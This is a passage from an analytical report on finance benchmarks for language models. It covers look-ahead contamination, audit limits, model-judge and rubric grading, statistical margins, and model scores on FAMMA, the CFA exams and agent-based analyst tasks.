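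Llama's stated cutoff was conservative. Using only events from 2024 onwards would have excluded everything the model was shown to have learned, but it would also have shortened the test period. One model is not enough to show that stated cutoffs are always safe.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found a later boundary for the same model. It measured how confidently Llama recalled what happened to companies when given the date but not the outcome. The model was often confident about dates before December 2023. In 6,619 queries about company results after that date, the confidence measure never reached 0.00001. The two studies' results may differ because a model can be confident that a company had a bad quarter without recalling exact monthly figures, and because confidence is not the same as accuracy.

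Memory of this kind can make a model look like a good investor. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites tests with a framework called FINSABER, in which much of the extra return from trading strategies based on language models disappeared after corrections for look-ahead bias and for survivorship bias, which comes from testing only on companies that stayed in business. Look-ahead bias therefore explains at most part of the apparent skill, and the summary doesn't separate the two effects.

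The cleanest test uses events that have not happened yet, but researchers have to wait for the results. Another option is a model trained only on text from before a fixed date. Qian and colleagues tested three families of these models, which scored near chance both before and after their cutoffs. The models are small and seem to have memorised few of the facts, so they avoid hindsight but are too weak to substitute for the leading models.

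Knowing what happened later rarely helps a model answer a textbook question. The Sharpe ratio of Wildcat Fund, for example, does not depend on later events, and neither do the answers to most questions in FAMMA.

### Secrecy against audit

The measures that prevent leaks also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes. Because outside reviewers could read the material, they found errors in 2.2% of FinRetrieval's published answers and problems in 12% of BigFinanceBench's public questions. They could not check LivePro in the same way. The instruction to answer as of March 2026 was also discovered only because Samaya had published its code. However, a developer can publish the software that runs its tests and still keep most of the questions private, as Vals AI does.

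FAMMA has a public set, FAMMA-Basic, and a private set, LivePro. Different people wrote and checked the two sets, so readers can learn little about LivePro by auditing FAMMA-Basic. A public sample is informative about hidden questions only if it comes from the same process and the makers have not checked it more carefully than the rest.

Even a representative sample has to be fairly large to show that few of the hidden questions are faulty. If reviewers found no errors in Finance Agent's 27 public questions, up to about 10% of the hidden ones could still be faulty. With 50 error-free questions, the limit would be about 6%. Releasing more questions would give a better estimate of the error rate but leave fewer for the private test.

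Published errors can help detect contamination. If two digits are swapped in an answer key, a model is unlikely to make the same mistake independently. A model that repeats several such errors has probably seen the key, or a source with the same errors. Auditors who find typing errors in a public benchmark could therefore test models on those questions before asking the makers to correct the errors.

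Benchmark makers could also publish questions after retiring them. Vals AI no longer runs the second version of Finance Agent on new models. If version 2.1 doesn't reuse the 450 old test questions, Vals AI could release them with their answers so that outsiders could check its published scores. This check would come too late for anyone who had already chosen a model based on those scores, but it would show how reliable the company's review process is.

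The makers could hire outside experts to solve a random sample of the questions still in use, in confidence and without seeing the answers. They could then publish how often the experts disagreed with the answer key. LivePro is small enough for the experts to solve all of it. Readers would still have to trust the experts, but they could be people with no stake in the benchmark or the models it ranks.

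## Grading responses with model judges and rubrics

Grading a response means comparing it with the answer key, which is easy when the response is a multiple-choice letter. But an open-ended response may run to several paragraphs, and paying finance professionals to read thousands of them for every new model would be very expensive. Many benchmark makers therefore use a model judge, a language model that marks each response correct or incorrect.

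### FAMMA's procedure

Xue and colleagues ask each model for an answer and an explanation of up to 400 words. They then treat the two question formats differently:

- *Multiple-choice questions.* A pattern-matching program looks for the chosen letter in the response, and GPT-4o looks for it separately. If they find different letters, an annotator reads the response and decides.
- *Open questions.* GPT-4o receives the context, the question, the model's answer and explanation, and the reference answer. Its instructions describe it as a finance teacher reviewing a student's work, and it replies "correct" or "incorrect".

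Checking the answer letters twice is sensible because a simple program could pick out the A in "Option A is too low, so I choose C", a mistake GPT-4o is unlikely to make. GPT-4o alone grades the open questions, which make up 46% of FAMMA-Basic but 85% of LivePro, so an unreliable judge would affect LivePro much more.

The judge's instructions also don't cover responses whose answer and explanation conflict. The judge receives both, but isn't told which one to mark. In one response that Xue and colleagues print, GPT-4o, as the test taker, correctly adds up an expected return of 10.4% but then concludes that it is 10.88%.

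Xue and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, so at zero the same response should get the same mark every time. Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate, because a judge that misreads a response will probably misread it again.

The paper reports no comparison between GPT-4o's marks and human marks. Experts checked how GPT-4o had sorted wrong answers into types of error, such as gaps in knowledge, but GPT-4o had already marked all of those answers wrong, so the check could not reveal wrong answers that it had accepted. Such answers would also affect FAMMA's training data, because the team kept a DeepSeek-R1 solution only if GPT-4o accepted its final answer.

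Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the judge sometimes hallucinates, and they expect newer models to do better. But scores from a better judge would be hard to compare with old ones unless it also regraded the old responses.

### Marking an explanation

Xue and colleagues consider a right-or-wrong mark for open questions "straightforward to determine" because they expect each question to have only one correct answer. This is reasonable for a Sharpe ratio, although someone still has to choose the error margin. It is less convincing for the question about which manufacturer has more invested in current assets and the reason for the difference.

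GPT-4o receives the company's name as the reference answer but not the rationale, so it has no reference to compare the explanation with. A response that named the right company but gave a nonsensical reason would still match the reference answer.

Giving the judge the rationale, which points mainly to larger sales, would help, but the judge might then reject another equally defensible explanation. For example, a student could say that the company holds more cash and inventory, which account for $20,761 of the $22,515 difference.

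People find explanations hard to mark too. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions. Experts wrote 160 new business and finance questions to be difficult and unambiguous, and the other 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older general benchmark. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each response against a human-written reference answer, and had to mark the whole response wrong if any part was wrong.

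For 13% of the responses, the analysts reached no consensus or agreed only that they were not sure. The labels released with *No Free Labels* include GPT-4o's answer to a follow-up question in a conversation about defined benefit and defined contribution pensions. One analyst marked it correct and the other two were not sure. The first analyst apparently took 32 seconds and the others more than five minutes each. If finance graduates can't agree on whether such a response is correct with the reference answer in view, a model's one-word verdict deserves some caution.

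### How much the reference answer helps

Krumdick and colleagues then had models mark the same responses under three conditions: with no reference answer, with one the judge had generated, and with the human-written one. The table gives each judge's agreement with the analysts' consensus, measured as Cohen's kappa.

| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written answer |
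|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, questions it had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, questions it had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it had answered correctly | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

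Without a human-written answer, both judges did poorly on questions they could not answer themselves. Providing one removed most of this weakness and mattered more than the judge's own ability. Llama answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with GPT-4o's 68%, but it was at least as good a judge when given a human-written answer.

The reference answer has to be right. GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. Judges scored low when using their own wrong answers, which suggests how badly an error in a finance benchmark's answer key could distort grading.

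FAMMA's judge works under the best of the three conditions, because people wrote the reference answers. However, the finance answers in *No Free Labels* include the full working, while FAMMA's may be a single name or number. Even a kappa of 0.68 corresponds to only roughly 84% agreement if about half of the responses are correct. At that rate, the judge would mark about 14 of a model's 88 open answers on LivePro differently from a group of analysts. Some of these errors would cancel out in the total. On the other hand, the published kappas leave out the 13% of responses that people found hardest to mark.

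### Judges compared with financial experts

*SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge on 565 questions about US company filings. GPT-4o scores each response five times, giving 0 (incorrect), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (correct) each time. A total of 6 or more earns a final score of 2, a total of 4 or 5 earns 1, and anything lower earns 0.

The five scores never differed by more than one point, so a total of 6 means four 1s and a single 2. One full mark out of five is therefore enough. (The paper says a single zero is likewise enough for a final score of 0, but four 1s and a zero add up to 4, which earns a 1.)

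Financial experts independently scored 124 answers to 62 questions. GPT-4o wrote half of the answers and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the other half. GPT-4o was also the judge, and its final score matched the experts' score 75% of the time. It gave the same score in all five runs for 85.5% of the answers, so a judge can be more consistent than it is accurate.

Ben Yoash and colleagues also tried other models as the judge. The last column below follows from the other two.

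| Judge | Its full marks that experts confirmed | Experts' full marks that it also gave | Full marks it gives for every 100 from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 80% | 88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 86% | 108 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93% | 46.5% | 50 |

On the same answers, Llama would give more than twice as many full marks as GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's full marks are the most reliable, but it does not give full marks to more than half of the answers that experts considered fully correct. If a benchmark reported only the first column, GPT-4o-mini would look like the best judge of the three.

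The team chose the 62 questions because several automated judges had scored them differently. At least one judge must be wrong in each case, so these questions are harder to mark than most. A random sample would include many responses that every judge marks correctly, which is why Ben Yoash and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound. They are probably right, but judges can also agree on a wrong mark, for example because the reference answer is wrong, and this sample was not designed to find such cases. The team also chose the cut-offs of 4 and 6 to fit these same 124 answers, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new answers.

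Agrawal and colleagues avoided the second problem in FinTradeBench by choosing their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before testing it. A reviewer then scored 48 responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity, without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had scored them. The judge's ratings matched the reviewer's exactly in 76.6% of cases and were within one point in 96.9%. On relevance, the judge's ratings were about 0.3 points higher on average.

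The responses came in 24 pairs, and the reviewer also chose the better one in each pair or called a tie. In the 15 pairs with a preference, the judge always scored the preferred response higher. In the nine ties, the judge gave equal scores only twice. It therefore seems good at detecting clear differences, but small gaps between its scores may not reflect differences an expert would notice. With only 15 pairs, though, a judge that reversed the reviewer's preference 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching all 15.

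### How often experts agree with each other

Agrawal and colleagues had only one reviewer for this check, so their results can't show whether a second expert would have matched the first more closely than the judge did. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) provides this comparison for 4,052 judgements on whether a research report satisfied a rubric point. Three financial analysts with about ten years' experience agreed with each other 81% of the time, while models and analysts agreed 85% of the time.

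This doesn't mean that the models were better judges, because they may only have made fewer careless errors, which would raise their agreement with everyone. The published figures imply that the analysts also split on many of the points on which all three models agreed, about 23% if every judgement was yes-or-no.

Some other agreement figures are weaker evidence than they appear:

- *ICBCBench* (2026) found that model judges agreed with experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.638. But the team had kept only 36 samples on which experts had a strong consensus, so the result says little about disputed reports.
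- *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) had three finance professionals review a 10% sample of a judge's work, and presents kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 as support for the judge. According to the table's caption, these values are averages across pairs of experts. If so, they measure how far the experts agreed with each other, and three experts could agree perfectly that a judge was wrong.

### Rubric scores

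A right-or-wrong mark ignores everything except the result. A rubric also gives credit for the steps:

rubric score = points earned / points available

Suppose a question asks for the ratio of net debt to EBITDA at Alder Tools, an invented company. Net debt is borrowings minus cash, and lenders use the ratio to judge whether a company has borrowed too much. Response A finds all the figures but divides EBITDA by net debt and reports 0.25. Response B takes net debt and EBITDA directly from the company's results announcement and correctly reports 4.0.

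| What the response must do | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find borrowings of $480 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Find cash of $120 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Get net debt of $360 million | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Find operating profit of $70 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Find depreciation and amortisation of $20 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Get EBITDA of $90 million | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Get a ratio of 4.0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
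| **Total** | **12** | **8** | **8** |

Both responses score 67%. The rubric correctly shows that response A was nearly correct, which a plain "incorrect" would hide. But a lender who relied on response A's answer would think that a heavily indebted company had hardly any debt. Response B is right, and it loses four points only because the rubric's author expected a longer solution.

Giving the final ratio 10 points instead of 4 would separate A, at 44%, from B, at 78%. It would also make the score more like a right-or-wrong mark, and B would still lose points for using a valid method.

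### Where the two kinds of score differ

Wang and colleagues had two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, mark each rubric point and the final answer in BigFinanceBench, then averaged the results. The judges could also see the agent's searches and calculations, so a figure could earn points even if it didn't appear in the final answer.

Across ten models, the rubric score was on average 16 percentage points higher than the share of correct final answers. The two measures put 41 of the 45 model pairs in the same order. Three of the four exceptions involve Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranks fifth on final answers and eighth on the rubric.

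| Model | Rubric score | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 47.3% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% |

Unfinished attempts probably explain part of this. Each agent had 50 steps per question, and Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.6 both ran out before submitting an answer in about a third of their attempts. Those attempts could still earn points for any figures the agent had found.

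About 30% of BigFinanceBench's points are for finding information, so an agent that found everything and calculated nothing would score roughly 30%. Whether it deserves that credit depends on the user, because its work would help an analyst who intended to do the calculation anyway but not someone who only wanted the answer.

Rubric writers can't anticipate every valid method, and Wang and colleagues' rule about what 95 of 100 experts would expect only reduces the problem. A single reference answer can also lead a judge to reject a valid method. One SECQUE question is about what the debt-to-equity ratio of Discover, a US credit card company and bank, indicates about its financial stability. The reference answer gives a ratio of 9.2, which counts all liabilities as debt, including customers' deposits. An analyst who counted only borrowings would get 1.44. Both definitions are in use, but a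 judge given only the reference answer would probably mark the second ratio wrong. Ben Yoash and colleagues acknowledge that some SECQUE questions have more than one correct calculation.

### Changing the judge

BigFinanceBench's two judges agreed almost perfectly on final answers, with kappas of at least 0.95, but differed more on rubric points. The scores below are approximations calculated from the published averages and the gaps between the judges.

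| Model | Gemini as judge | Claude Opus as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.9% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 61.5% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.1% | 59.0% | 58.5% |

GPT-5.5 ranks last of the three models with one judge and first with the other. Claude Opus graded GPT-5.5 more leniently than it graded either Claude model, so the difference isn't simply a judge favouring its own model family. Averaging two judges' scores makes the result less dependent on either judge, but it doesn't show which one is closer to an expert. The models that re-checked FrontierFinance's rubrics also differed in strictness.

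*FORCE-Bench* (2026) compared two judges on the same responses from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. On some criteria, such as the quality of citations in company research, the two judges' rankings of the responses were unrelated. But the main conclusion held, because Haiku's accuracy was about 0.45 even after an adjustment in its favour, far below the best system's 0.77. Large gaps between systems can therefore remain after a change of judge, even when detailed scores differ.

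### What to publish

Outsiders need more than the judge's name to check a benchmark's grading. The most useful material would be:

- the exact version of the judge, its full instructions and any rules for combining several marks
- the models' responses, with the judge's mark for each one
- marks from at least two experts on a random sample, including responses that the judge accepted
- how often the experts agreed with each other, and how often the judge made each kind of mistake
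- scores from a second judge, and both rubric and final-answer scores where a benchmark uses a rubric

The two kinds of mistake need separate figures because they affect strong and weak models differently. If a model's true score is *a*, and the judge accepts a share *t* of correct responses and a share *f* of wrong ones, the published score will be

*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

With *t* at 95% and *f* at 10%, a model that deserves 80% gets 78%, and one that deserves 20% gets 27%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 51. If the benchmark's makers publish *t* and *f*, readers can reverse the calculation:

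*a* = (published score − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these two rates in its estimates of model performance and lets them vary between groups of responses. A judge may be reliable on easy questions and poor on those it can't answer itself, in which case a single pair of rates would correct too much for some groups and too little for others.

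The human check can be small. If experts marked 200 responses and found the judge wrong on 10 of them, its true error rate would probably be between 3% and 9%. For LivePro, experts could mark all 88 of a model's open answers.

Some teams already publish part of this material. Wang and colleagues released their grading program and 1,500 agent runs on BigFinanceBench's 50 public questions, so others can grade the same runs with a different judge. Krumdick and colleagues released each analyst's marks separately, which lets others test a new judge against them and see which responses the analysts disagreed about.

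## What models score and what the scores show

The newest model on FAMMA's leaderboard dates from March 2025, so the scores there describe an earlier generation of models. They are still the most detailed results for this benchmark, and they show that a small test set supports few firm conclusions. Evidence on current models comes from professional exams and from tests modelled on the work of analysts and bankers.

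### FAMMA's first results

In 2024, the best models answered about 42% of FAMMA's test questions correctly, compared with about 56% for two finance professionals.

| Test taker | Overall | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals | 56.2% | 61.4% | 57.1% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 47.3% | 39.9% | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.8% | 47.4% | 41.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 34.5% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 35.7% |
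| Claude 3 Sonnet | 31.6% | 31.9% | 29.0% | 32.6% |

(These figures come from the results table. In their text, Xue and colleagues give 42.1% for GPT-4o and 57.0% for the professionals.)

The professionals were two volunteers. One has a master's degree in finance from a US institution, and the other studied mathematics and finance at a French grande école. The first answered half of the English questions and all the Chinese ones, and the second answered the rest. They could consult textbooks but not search the web.

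The two volunteers answered different questions, so the 56% doesn't measure how often two professionals would agree. Xue and colleagues don't report a separate score for each volunteer, and individual scores of 65% and 46% would give the same combined figure. At three minutes per question, the volunteers would have needed roughly 44 and 38 hours, so tiredness may have lowered their scores.

Xue and colleagues compare the human score with 62%, a figure they estimated for CFA candidates but did not measure. They started from an unofficial estimate of the pass mark, 68%, and lowered it for the medium and hard questions.

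The 14-point gap between GPT-4o and the professionals is too large to be due to chance in which questions were selected. It is much less certain that the two professionals tested represent their profession. By early 2025 the gap had closed, with o1 answering 88% of FAMMA-Basic questions correctly.

*FinMR* (2025), a rival benchmark, criticises FAMMA for missing images, which would leave some questions unanswerable. If o1 did not memorise answers or guess many of them from the options, its 88% score means that at most about 12% of the questions could be unanswerable or have a wrong reference answer.

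GPT-4o scored 45% in English, 38% in Chinese and 33% in French. Xue and colleagues suggest weaker training in Chinese as one reason. But each language has its own questions, so the French questions may be harder. Some of the groups are also small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of the 32 hard French questions and GPT-4o 23%, a difference of about eight questions.

### LivePro with and without Python

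On its own, o1 answered 53 of LivePro's 103 items correctly (51.4%), according to the results table. When it could write and run Python code, it answered 81 correctly (78.6%).

| Hard questions | o1 alone | o1 with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy calculation | 0% | 62.5% |
| Other | 38.8% | 38.8% |

A simulation or a numerical optimisation can take thousands of steps. A model can't reliably write these out as text, but a short program finishes them in seconds. The original score of zero was therefore weak evidence about o1's grasp of finance. o1 must have known how to set up many of these problems, because Python only runs the steps o1 wrote. No analyst would do such calculations by hand, so the score with Python better indicates how useful the model would be.

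Python did not change the score on the other hard questions, where the difficulty presumably lies in choosing a method or interpreting a result. But that score, 38.8%, is probably 7 correct answers out of 18, from six distinct questions each asked in three languages, so the lack of change is weak evidence about hard financial reasoning in general.

### Why GPT-4o's answers were wrong

In 2024, Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of GPT-4o's wrong answers into five types. They then retested GPT-4o on the same questions in two ways. In one test they gave it passages from CFA study notes, and in the other they had it work step by step, with the option to try another method or recheck its earlier answer before finishing.

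| Type of error | Share of errors | Corrected with study notes | Corrected step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in financial knowledge | 42.5% | 10 | 8 |
| Unclear or contradictory answer | 17.5% or 27.5% | 5 | 20 |
| Calculation error | 17.5% | 8 | 13 |
| Misread data | Less common | 0 | 0 |
| Missed context | Less common | 1 | 3 |
| **Published total** | | **20** | **44** |

One of the knowledge errors was about "high-touch" trading, in which a human broker handles an order. GPT-4o treated this as the usual method for large trades in exchange-traded derivatives. Brokers mainly use it for investments that are hard to sell quickly, whereas these derivatives are usually easy to trade.

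The figures are somewhat inconsistent. The paper gives both 17.5% and 27.5% for unclear answers. The higher figure is more plausible, because working step by step corrected 20 of these answers, and 17.5% of 100 is fewer than 20. The study-notes column adds up to 24, not 20. Gaps in knowledge were probably the largest group, but the exact shares are not reliable.

The experiment also makes both methods look better than they are, because Xue and colleagues repeated only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, so its score could not fall. Some of the 44 corrections might have come from asking again, especially where GPT-4o had done the calculation correctly and then written down a different number. A fair test would include questions it had answered correctly, to see how many it gets wrong with the new method.

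In the 2025 experiments, retrieving textbook passages did not improve scores. A small search model with 305 million parameters selected the five passages most similar to the question, and the prompt for the tested model included the instruction to answer "based on the provided information". A passage can resemble a question without containing the formula needed to answer it, and the instruction may also make a model less likely to use what it learned in training. So the result is evidence against this search method, but it doesn't show that reference material is useless.

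Later evidence suggests that letting models search the web and run programs can help. On the 2026 Japanese exams in JFinBench, Sugiura and colleagues found that most errors came from missing knowledge and very few from calculation. When models had these tools, the gap between Claude Fable 5 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shrank from 12 points to about 4.

### How precise a LivePro score is

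A score of 60% on LivePro is exact as a description of those 103 items. It becomes uncertain when someone uses it to predict how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. For *n* independent questions and a score of *p*, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 103 independent questions and a score of 60%, this gives ±9.5 points. But LivePro's items are not independent, since its 34 or so distinct questions come from seven problems. If results on two questions from the same problem have a correlation of *ρ*, and each problem has *m* questions, the margin grows by a factor of

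√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

| What counts as independent | Margin at a score of 60% |
|---|---|
| All 103 items | ±9.5 points |
| 34 distinct questions | ±16.5 points |
| 34 questions with a correlation of 0.2 within each problem | ±22 points |
| Only the seven problems | ±36 points |

The 0.2 is illustrative. The last row assumes the extreme case, where a model gets either all the questions from a problem right or all of them wrong, and the formula is crude for a sample of seven. The realistic margin is probably between the second row and the last, so small differences on the leaderboard mean very little. In the results table, o1 leads DeepSeek-R1 by five items, or fewer than two distinct questions.

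Some newer benchmarks report this kind of uncertainty. *FinGREAT* (2026), which tests how well models classify information from company filings, uses a *cluster bootstrap*. This method draws whole filings at random, some more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the margin. Questions about the same filing stay together, so the method doesn't treat them as independent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 92.8%, with ranges of about 90% to 95%. Four other models scored between 91.3% and 92.5%, so there is little basis for ranking the top six.

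Comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing their separate margins of error, because both face the same easy and hard questions. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.3% and GPT-6 Astra 50.2% on the test's more demanding quality measure, each with a margin of error of over 3 points. The margins overlap, but a task-by-task comparison found Gemini significantly better. The same method found no significant difference between Gemini and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 1.3 points lower than Gemini.

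The effect of Python on o1 also looks real when compared this way. The gain of 28 items is equivalent to about nine distinct questions. If nine questions improved and none got worse, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%. The evidence would be weaker if most of the nine came from a single problem.

### Eighteen portfolio questions

LivePro has 18 questions on portfolio management, and leading models scored under 5% on them. One correct answer out of 18 would be 5.6%, so a model that scored below 5% in a single run must have got none right.

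The questions may be very hard, or they may have a wrong reference answer or lack an assumption that the expert made when solving them. Outsiders can't tell which without the answer key. The 18 items are probably six distinct questions in three languages, so one faulty problem could affect most of them.

If none of the portfolio items has a correct reference answer, even a perfect model would normally score no more than 82.5% on LivePro. With Python, o1 missed only 22 items. If it still failed all 18 portfolio items, it answered 95% of the others correctly, and LivePro is nearly solved apart from six doubtful questions.

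The benchmark's makers could compare the models' wrong answers. If models from different developers all gave the same answer and it differed from the key, the makers would need to recheck the key. Varied answers would suggest that the question is hard or leaves too much open. Because models may also share mistakes, portfolio managers would still need to solve the questions without seeing the key or the models' answers.

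### FAMMA and newer models

There seem to be no published FAMMA scores for the leading models of 2026. In June 2025, Lan and colleagues used FAMMA-Basic to test small models trained for reasoning, including their own. These models scored about 25% to 28%, below Claude 3 Sonnet's score from 2024. These results don't show how well a large current model would do.

*UniFinEval* (January 2026) is a more recent comparison of models with human experts. It tests models on financial text, images and video. On its most complex tasks, the experts scored 85.2% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 61.1%. FAMMA's human baseline was out of date within months, and this one may be too, because Google has since released newer models.

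### From failing to passing the CFA exams

In October 2023, Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on mock exams for CFA Levels I and II. According to CXO Advisory's *AI CFAs?*, ChatGPT seemed unlikely to pass, while GPT-4 might pass if it was first given some worked examples.

Two years later, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, gave old and new models the same 980 mock questions. These are their results when the models had to reason step by step:

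| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple-choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

All six of the newest models in the study passed all three levels. The highest score on any part was Gemini's 97.6% on Level I without the step-by-step instruction. (The abstract assigns it to Level II by mistake, while The Decoder's *Reasoning models now ace all three CFA exam levels* has it right.)

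Retesting the old models was useful because the exams had changed. Only 22% of the Level I questions required a calculation, compared with 42% in the 2023 study. If the newer exam were much easier, the older models should have scored higher on it, but GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning scored 73% on Level I in both studies. The rise to 97% therefore reflects better models, although some of the practice questions may have been in their training data.

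Whether a model passed is less certain than its score, because it depends on the pass mark chosen. Patel and colleagues required 70% overall for Level I, 60% for Level II and 63% for Level III, with minimum scores for each topic at the first two levels. CXO Advisory notes that the 2023 study took its pass marks from Reddit, and Patel and colleagues reused them for Levels I and II. The exact mark hardly matters for a model that scores above 90%, but GPT-4 missed the Level III mark by only one point and would have passed if it had been set slightly lower.

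The scores for written answers are also harder to interpret because a model, o4-mini, graded them. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour longer answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score from 86.6% to 92.0% but slightly lowered its multiple-choice scores. One would expect this pattern if part of the written gain came from longer answers.

The finer comparisons again depend on few questions. Patel and colleagues describe a trade-off between Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 86.4% on the Level III multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which scored at most 81.8%, a difference of six questions out of 132. They also call ethics a persistent weakness, with error rates of 17% to 21% at Level II. The two Level II exams together have about 24 ethics questions, so the leading models missed four or five.

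### Results on analysts' and bankers' work

Scores are lower when a model has to find its own information. Vals AI published these results for version 2.1 of its Finance Agent benchmark on 19 November 2026:

| Rank | Model | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% | $4.83 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.6% | $5.85 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9% | $8.91 |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 67.5% | $0.18 |
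| 20 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 62.9% | $0.47 |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.8% | $7.98 |

If this version has 450 test questions, like the one before it, the leading scores each have a margin of error of about 4 points. The top eight models are within 2.3 points of each other, so their order may well be chance. Costs differ far more than scores, with Inkling 2 Small scoring only two points below the leader at about one twenty-seventh of the cost.

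A test by Handshake AI is closer to a banker's daily work. According to 商傳媒's *頂尖 AI 實測投行初階工作 合格率僅一成難以替代人力* (2026), a Chinese-language news report based on eFinancialCareers, the agents worked with email, chat, a calendar and shared files, and had to handle more than 1,300 simulated emails and build financial models. Human bankers typically need 15 to 30 hours for the work. Unlike the company's earlier BankerToolBench, the test can also correct an input late in the process.

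The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached the pass standard on only about 11% of tasks. With partial credit, the top three models averaged about 70%. Many of their mistakes were ones people also make, such as citing the wrong figure or forgetting to attach a file. Junior bankers would probably fail some of these tasks for the same reasons, so their pass rate would help in judging the 11%.

### Most of the points, few finished tasks

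It may seem odd that a model can earn 70% of the points and pass only one task in nine. But if a task has *k* independent parts and the model gets each one right with probability *s*, it gets all of them right with probability

*s*<sup>*k*</sup>

With *s* at 70% and six parts, the result is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) lets us compare the two kinds of score on 615 questions. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

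| Model | With partial credit | Whole answer correct | Number of independent parts that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 32.4% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% | 4.5 |

The simple formula fits surprisingly well, although real errors are not independent. It also suggests that pass rates can rise quickly, so a low pass rate today is weak evidence that progress will be slow. If each of Handshake AI's tasks behaved like six independent parts, a model that raised its partial credit from 70% to 90% would go from passing about 12% of tasks to about 53%.

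An analyst who reviews everything anyway may still benefit from work that is 70% right, depending on how easy the mistakes are to find. A missing attachment takes seconds to fix, but a wrong figure deep in a valuation could take hours to find. Neither score measures the time spent finding and fixing mistakes.

### Do exam scores predict work scores?

Several models have taken both the Japanese exams in JFinBench and the Finance Agent test.

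| Model | Japanese exams | Finance Agent 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable (5 on the exams, 5.2 on Finance Agent) | 95.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 61.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 73.1% | 62.9% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 58.2% | 61.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 57.7% | 60.6% |
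| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The models' rankings on the exams and on Finance Agent are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.14 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). Without Claude, which took the tests in different versions, the correlation is −0.18. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 43 points lower than GPT-6 Astra on the exams but 3 points higher on Finance Agent.

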